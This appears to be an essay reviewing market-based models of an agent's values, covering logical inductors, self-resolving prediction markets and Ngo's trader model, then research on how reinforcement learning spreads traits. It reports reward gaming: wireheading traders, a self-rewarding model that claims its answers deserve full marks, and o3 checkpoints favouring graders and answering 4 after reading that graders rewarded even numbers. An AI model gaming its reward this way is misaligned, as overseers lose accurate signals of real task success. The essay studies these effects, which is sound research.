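Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a more ambitious approach for claims that people call subjective. Perhaps no future observation will directly reveal whether Bob committed a crime, but the claim is connected to others that matter, such as whether evidence will turn up or whether an employer who hires Bob will find office supplies missing. One can treat "Bob committed the crime" as a useful fiction that summarises these connections. A market would need a way to choose which fictions to create and how to settle bets on them, which the researchers leave as an open problem.

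"Anna cares more about honesty than about kindness" could be a summary of this sort. It helps predict what she will tell the next friend and which of her answers she will regret. Traders who understood her could make money from these predictions, so betting on them seems a promising way for an observer to price claims about her values. It works less well if Anna consults the prices to decide what to do. A high price for honesty would then lead her to tell the truth, and her behaviour would confirm the price.

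### Bets on the market's later prices

A trader doesn't have to wait for a claim to be settled if it can sell its shares. The market's later prices could therefore determine who wins. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about how a logical inductor's prices relate to its expectations of later ones. For any efficiently generated sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞

Here f(n) is a later day that a program can compute quickly, such as day 2n, and Eₙ is the expected value calculated from the prices on day n. Today's price ends up close to the price the market expects for the later day.

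Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* explains the idea with two bets. One is a share in a claim, and the other is a contract that pays whatever the share costs on a certain later day. Both will be worth the same on that day, so they should cost the same today. If the share costs 50 cents and the contract 60 cents, a trader can buy the share, sell the contract, and keep the 10-cent difference. On the later day, the trader can sell the share for exactly what it owes on the contract. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms derived this property, called the martingale property, from consistency over time without assuming any particular rule for changing one's beliefs.

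If the theorem applied to values, it would rule out predictable changes in them. An agent that expects to price "family matters more than work" at 80 cents in ten years could not keep the price at 50 cents today. But the theorem constrains only how prices change. A price for honesty could stay at 75 cents forever, or at 45 cents, and match its expected later price either way.

Trusting one's later opinions isn't always sensible. The statistician Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rationality requires such trust, using a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time. Maher (1992) replied in *Diachronic Rationality* with the case of someone who may become sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely. A requirement to trust later opinions would force this person to believe now that, if they became sure, they would be right.

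*Radical Probabilism* limits this trust to opinions that come from a "virtuous epistemic process". Someone can trust the results of further thought without trusting whatever they would believe after taking a psychedelic pill. This seems right, but it requires a way to tell good changes from bad ones. A test on a closed track would show whether the drinker could drive. If someone comes to care less about honesty after ten years in a profitable business, no similar test shows whether they have grown wiser or become corrupt. Demski acknowledges that people have no clear specification of their own thinking, so they can't always tell whether a change continues it or disrupts it. Two reasoners can also meet all of the essay's standards and never trust each other, however long they think. They can expect to agree eventually where there is good feedback, but questions of value seem to lack it.

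Later opinions can settle bets about facts that nobody will ever check. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which people report probabilities one after another, and a random draw after each report decides whether the market ends. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money by improving on the previous report as a forecast of the final one. If the final report is r, a report of q scores

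r × ln q + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q)

and its author receives the difference between this score and that of the previous report. Suppose someone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If the final report is 0.8, they gain about 0.17 units, and if it is 0.4, they lose about the same amount. If everybody lazily repeats the same number, nobody improves on anything and nobody earns anything.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are rational, start from the same probabilities, and each have separate evidence about the same fact. The final report can stand in for that fact because it draws on more of the evidence. The same reasoning could apply to what Anna would decide after a year of careful thought, since her friends may each know something about it. But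 if there is no fact about whether honesty matters more than kindness, later participants have no additional evidence about it, only their own preferences.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, is sceptical of ordinary prediction markets that pay out according to their own final prices, and calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market where psychologists bet on whether experiments would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the participants according to the final prices, and none of them objected. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. This isn't evidence that the payment rule works, because the participants had expected the replications to settle their bets.

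A defender of markets in values could accept the circularity and define an agent's values as whatever its prices converge to. *Radical Probabilism* treats this kind of convergence as a form of objectivity. Opinions can change in almost any way at first but must eventually settle, and the purpose of thinking is to reach the settled answer quickly. On this view an agent can be wrong about its own values. For example, it might price honesty at 70 cents today even though that price will approach 40 cents in the limit.

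Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's game could settle bets about that limit, such as a bet on the claim "from some day on, the price of honesty stays below 50 cents". The holder names a day, the opponent names a later one, and the price on the later day decides the bet. If the claim is true, a program holding it can win by naming a late enough day. If it is false, an opposing program can always search until it finds a later day on which the price is at least 50 cents. The price of the claim therefore approaches $1 if the claim is true and zero if it is false.

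Bets about value would then be settled by a fact about only one agent's market. Two agents that started with different weights could each predict the limit of their own market perfectly and still give the friend opposite answers about the novel.

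## Whether the traders that predict best should decide what is valued

If no proof or observation can settle which values are right, an agent made of competing traders needs another way to decide how much each trader's values count. In Ngo's model, traders buy votes on values with money they earn partly by predicting accurately. A trader can therefore gain influence over what the agent values by making accurate predictions about other things.

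### Thirty bets on a bus

Suppose an agent has two traders with $1 each. One wants the agent to work and the other wants it to rest. Every day they bet on whether a certain bus will be late, which has nothing to do with rest or work. The bus is late 70% of the time. The trader that favors work puts the chance of this at 70%, and the trader that favors rest puts it at 50%.

Both follow the Kelly rule, which here means dividing all their money between "late" and "on time" shares in proportion to their beliefs. On the first day, a "late" share costs 60 cents. If the bus is late, the work trader ends up with 0.70 / 0.60, or about $1.17, and the rest trader with 0.50 / 0.60, or about 83 cents. A late bus always multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and a punctual one multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average of

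0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

per bet. Over 30 bets this adds up to about 2.47, which makes the work trader nearly 12 times as rich as the rest trader. It typically holds about 92% of the money, and 92% of the votes if both traders spend everything on votes. Under Ngo's random ballot, the agent would then choose work over rest about 92% of the time.

After 30 bets, the rest trader still has a 16% chance of being ahead, which happens if the bus is late on 18 days or fewer. After 100 bets, that chance is only about 2%, and the work trader typically holds more than 99.9% of the money. But the agent has learned only about the bus. If the two traders had swapped beliefs, the rest trader would have won by the same margin.

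### What accuracy is worth in a vote

The best defence of the rule starts from Ngo's expectation that successful traders will state values in the concepts they use to predict. Someone who values rest needs a workable idea of what rest is. Suppose one trader thinks an evening of scrolling on a phone is restful, and another thinks sleep is. If they bet on how alert the agent will be in the morning, the second trader will win the first one's money, and its votes for rest will then go to something that leaves the agent rested.

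The rule also takes influence away from confused parts of an agent. Part of someone may want revenge because it wrongly believes their colleagues are plotting against them. It would keep losing bets about what the colleagues do next, so its share of the vote would shrink. Giving each trader one vote instead would favour whichever trader made the most copies of itself, and fixed weights would require somebody to choose them.

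This defence works only when traders bet on the thing they value, because money won by betting on buses buys as many votes as money won by betting on sleep. A designer could give each trader a separate budget for each topic, so that bets on buses bought no votes about rest. But a trader could still know a lot about rest without knowing how much it matters compared with work. A kind nurse and a cruel interrogator may be equally good at predicting what will hurt, so they would earn the same money even though they would vote in opposite ways.

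Traders also build wealth more easily when they care about things that produce frequent bets that settle quickly. A trader that cares about daily sales figures can win money every day and reinvest it. One that cares about how a child's life will go may wait twenty years for its most important bet to pay out, though it could earn money in the meantime by forecasting things it doesn't care about.

The defence therefore justifies taking votes away from traders that misunderstand what they want, but it doesn't justify favouring one well-informed trader's values over another's just because the first is better at forecasting buses.

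### Traders that make their predictions come true

The bus example assumes that the traders have no influence over the bus. In Ngo's model, traders can also buy control of the agent's actions. A reader objected that a trader's best strategy might then be to cause as much chaos as possible, in ways that only it can predict.

For example, a trader could make a secret list of lefts and rights, win control of the agent's hand, and press the left and right keys in the order listed. To an opponent without the list, each press looks like a coin toss. If both traders start with equal wealth and follow the Kelly rule, the ratio of the controlling trader's wealth to its opponent's doubles with every press. After five presses, the controlling trader has 97% of the money, though the agent has learned nothing useful from its perfect predictions.

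Part of the answer is that control costs money. Suppose other traders would pay 60 cents for the next turn because they expect to earn that much by doing something useful. The trader with the list has $1.60. It pays just over 60 cents for control, earns no reward for pressing keys, and stakes its remaining dollar on the next press. Against one opponent with $1, it wins 33 cents and ends up 27 cents worse off, but against nine such opponents it wins 82 cents and ends up 22 cents ahead. The auction is therefore a weak defence when other traders have a lot of money at stake.

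The opponents can also stop betting on events that another trader controls. The price then moves to that trader's belief, which is correct, and the trader earns nothing. But the opponents have to learn which bets to avoid and may lose a lot of money first.

A logical inductor's limit on a trader's profits would apply even if the trader caused the events it bets on, but that limit can be enormous. The limit also covers only profits from predictions, and the trader could spend its winnings on votes long before reaching it.

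### A rich trader that sets its own reward

Another reader expected Ngo's model to lead to wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A trader would become rich, vote for a reward that it can earn easily, and keep earning it. For example, a trader with most of the votes might make tapping on a table worth 90 cents.

Ngo replied that the price of actions would rise. Any trader can make the agent tap on a table, so the others would bid for control too, until the winner was paying 90 cents to earn 90 cents. To keep making a profit, the rich trader would have to reward something that only it could do, which seems much harder. The reader answered that a trader with most of the money doesn't need to make a profit. If everyone breaks even on tapping, nobody's share of the wealth changes, and the agent keeps tapping.

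Ngo also wanted votes to have diminishing returns, so that spending 100 times as much would not buy 100 times the influence. One option is quadratic voting, where n votes cost n² dollars. If the work trader has $92 and the rest trader has $8, the work trader can buy about 9.6 votes and the rest trader about 2.8, so the work trader's share of the vote falls from 92% to 77%. The reader agreed that this would help, though it would also slow down good new ideas.

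However, quadratic voting works only if the agent can tell which traders are copies of each other, and a trader is a program that may be easy to copy. If the work trader splits into 92 copies with $1 each, the copies can buy 92 votes, or 97% of the total. If the rest trader responds by splitting into eight copies, the shares return to 92% and 8%.

Ngo's other reply was that traders can always earn money by predicting what the agent will see and hear. The rich trader can't use its votes to take this income away, which seems a better reason to reward prediction than any claim that good forecasters have good values. It could try to stop the income by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens, which Ngo compared to depression. But most other traders would give that outcome a very low reward, so this would work only if one trader already had a large proportion of the wealth. In the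 bus example, a trader typically takes about a month to become that rich.

Ngo accepts that no design can rule out wireheading completely. People, for example, join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. Ngo thinks the aim should be to make such outcomes as unlikely as possible.

A small experiment shows what can happen when a system sets its own reward without competitors. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. The 2,400 prompts were mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself.

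Zhong ran the training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. Half the runs used one version of the request for a reward, and half used another. All 60 ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some expressed love for the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it couldn't test Ngo's replies because it had no auction or rival traders. But it suggests that when a system sets its own reward, small accidents during training can greatly change what it ends up rewarding.

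### Newcomers with no money

A new trader may have a better idea of what the agent should value but no money to buy votes. The reader who raised the problem of wireheading suggested two remedies, without liking either. The agent could give money to traders at random, or it could explore by occasionally trying an action that didn't win the auction.

Exploration gives a newcomer a chance to act, but the existing votes still determine how that action is rewarded. If the agent rewards only tapping on tables, a newcomer that uses its turn to visit a friend gets no reward, however worthwhile the visit is. Another limit, which Ngo pointed out, is that an agent may come to expect such severe punishment for exploring that it almost never does.

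Allowances avoid these problems but can be extremely small. Under the example formula for Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, the tenth hypothesis on the list receives about 1.4 cents in total over the first million rounds. It will eventually be able to bid, but by then richer traders may have had control for a very long time.

Larger subsidies bring back the question of what should decide which values count. When the work and rest traders have $1 each, the work trader gains an average of about 4 cents per bet at the rest trader's expense. Whoever runs the market could return that money after every bet to keep the traders' wealth roughly equal. Rest would then not lose influence because its trader is worse at forecasting buses, which is irrelevant to the value of rest, but somebody would have had to decide that rest and work should have equal influence. Ngo's subsidy for a trader that cares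 about social status is similar, because evolution supplied the money regardless of the trader's forecasts.

### How traits spread in training

Training can strengthen some parts of a neural network at the expense of others, even though those parts don't have budgets as traders do. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes highly rewarded behaviour as reinforcing the motivation behind it, to the detriment of other motivations the model might have acted on in the same situation. A motivation can therefore gain influence because of the behaviour it happens to produce.

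Breeders have seen something similar in animals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare the foxes with their own subject, which is how reinforcement learning spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. They describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

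change in average trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same output. It is zero for a trait that can be read directly from the text, because the text stays the same.

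The equation also describes the two traders. Let s be 1 for the trader that wants work and 0 for the one that wants rest, with each weighted by its share of the money. A late bus on the first day multiplies their wealth by about 1.17 and 0.83, respectively. The covariance between s and these multipliers is 0.083, and the share of money behind work rises from 50% to 58.3%. It rises because the trader that wants work also happens to be better at predicting buses.

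Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea on a simple table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, but they varied how common a trait was among the good answers. Over 2,000 training steps, the trait spread when it was correlated with high quality and declined when it was correlated with low quality. It couldn't spread if no answer had it, just as a newcomer's values can't spread in a market if the newcomer has no money.

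They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user that was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. To measure how much the model relied on hints, the researchers asked it 512 questions with different wrong hints and checked whether its answers changed to match. By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong hint if at least half of the training hints had been correct. If 10% or 25% had been correct, or there had been no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect.

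This differs from the bus example because following hints did help the model earn reward during training. With four possible answers, a hint that is right half the time is more reliable than a guess. The table of prompts is a closer parallel, because the trait there contributed nothing.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of the change happened within about five training steps, although the model's accuracy continued to improve. The equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes from step to step. But the equation is a method of accounting and can't predict the whole course of training in advance.

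Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar purpose. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on more than one training pipeline. They want measurements to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, so developers can identify which pressures spread misaligned traits and address them.

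Reward-seeking is the habit of working out what will earn reward and then doing it. *Physics of RL* compares this general strategy with skills that help only on particular tasks. In its toy model, a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than its rival, and practice on one task partly carries over to similar ones. If the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, because progress on every task helps it on the others. A trader that uses one budget for all its bets would have a similar advantage if it could make money in every part of the market.

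The model makes strong assumptions, including that local skills never help a reward-seeker. A commenter also wanted it to include a penalty, since a network gains little from learning reward-seeking if it still needs a separate local skill for every task. Starting points also matter in such models. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses another such model to illustrate what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics.

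There is some evidence that a large model became more reward-seeking during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. For example, one copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership dislikes it, while the other read the reverse. If the first copy used the style more often than the second, the model was favoring what graders reward over what leadership prefers.

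Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When two other authorities, such as users and developers, conflicted in the documents, the gap stayed small. In a separate example, a late version was asked for a random odd number, found a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking every time, though the two models differ in too many ways to show what made the difference.

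### Selection by reward and selection by trading profit

A trader's profit from predictions depends on what happens, whether or not anyone approves of it, while a reward usually depends on somebody's judgement. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training that keeps copies of a model whose actions earn reward and drops the others. How often an action earns reward reflects the judgements built into this process. If an automatic scorer in a test environment checks only whether the model finished the task, finishing always earns the reward, even when a person would have objected. Selection by reward can therefore spread bad values, but unlike selection by prediction profits, it at least responds to someone's view of what is good.

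The two processes also give credit differently. A trader gains only from its own orders, and its values gain influence with it because they draw on the same budget. Training can reinforce a trait that appears in successful outputs even if the trait did nothing to make them successful. In a market, giving each trader separate budgets for predictions and values would weaken the connection between them. For training, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. Both remedies require someone to notice the connection and decide that it is bad.

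GRPO is like a market in one way. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, none is above average and the question has no effect on the model, just as traders stop profiting from a pattern once prices reflect it. But a trader in Ngo's model has to spend money on every vote and every turn in control, while a trait in a network can steer an output without spending anything. Training therefore has no counterpart to the rising price of actions, which was Ngo's main defence against a rich trader that sets its own reward.
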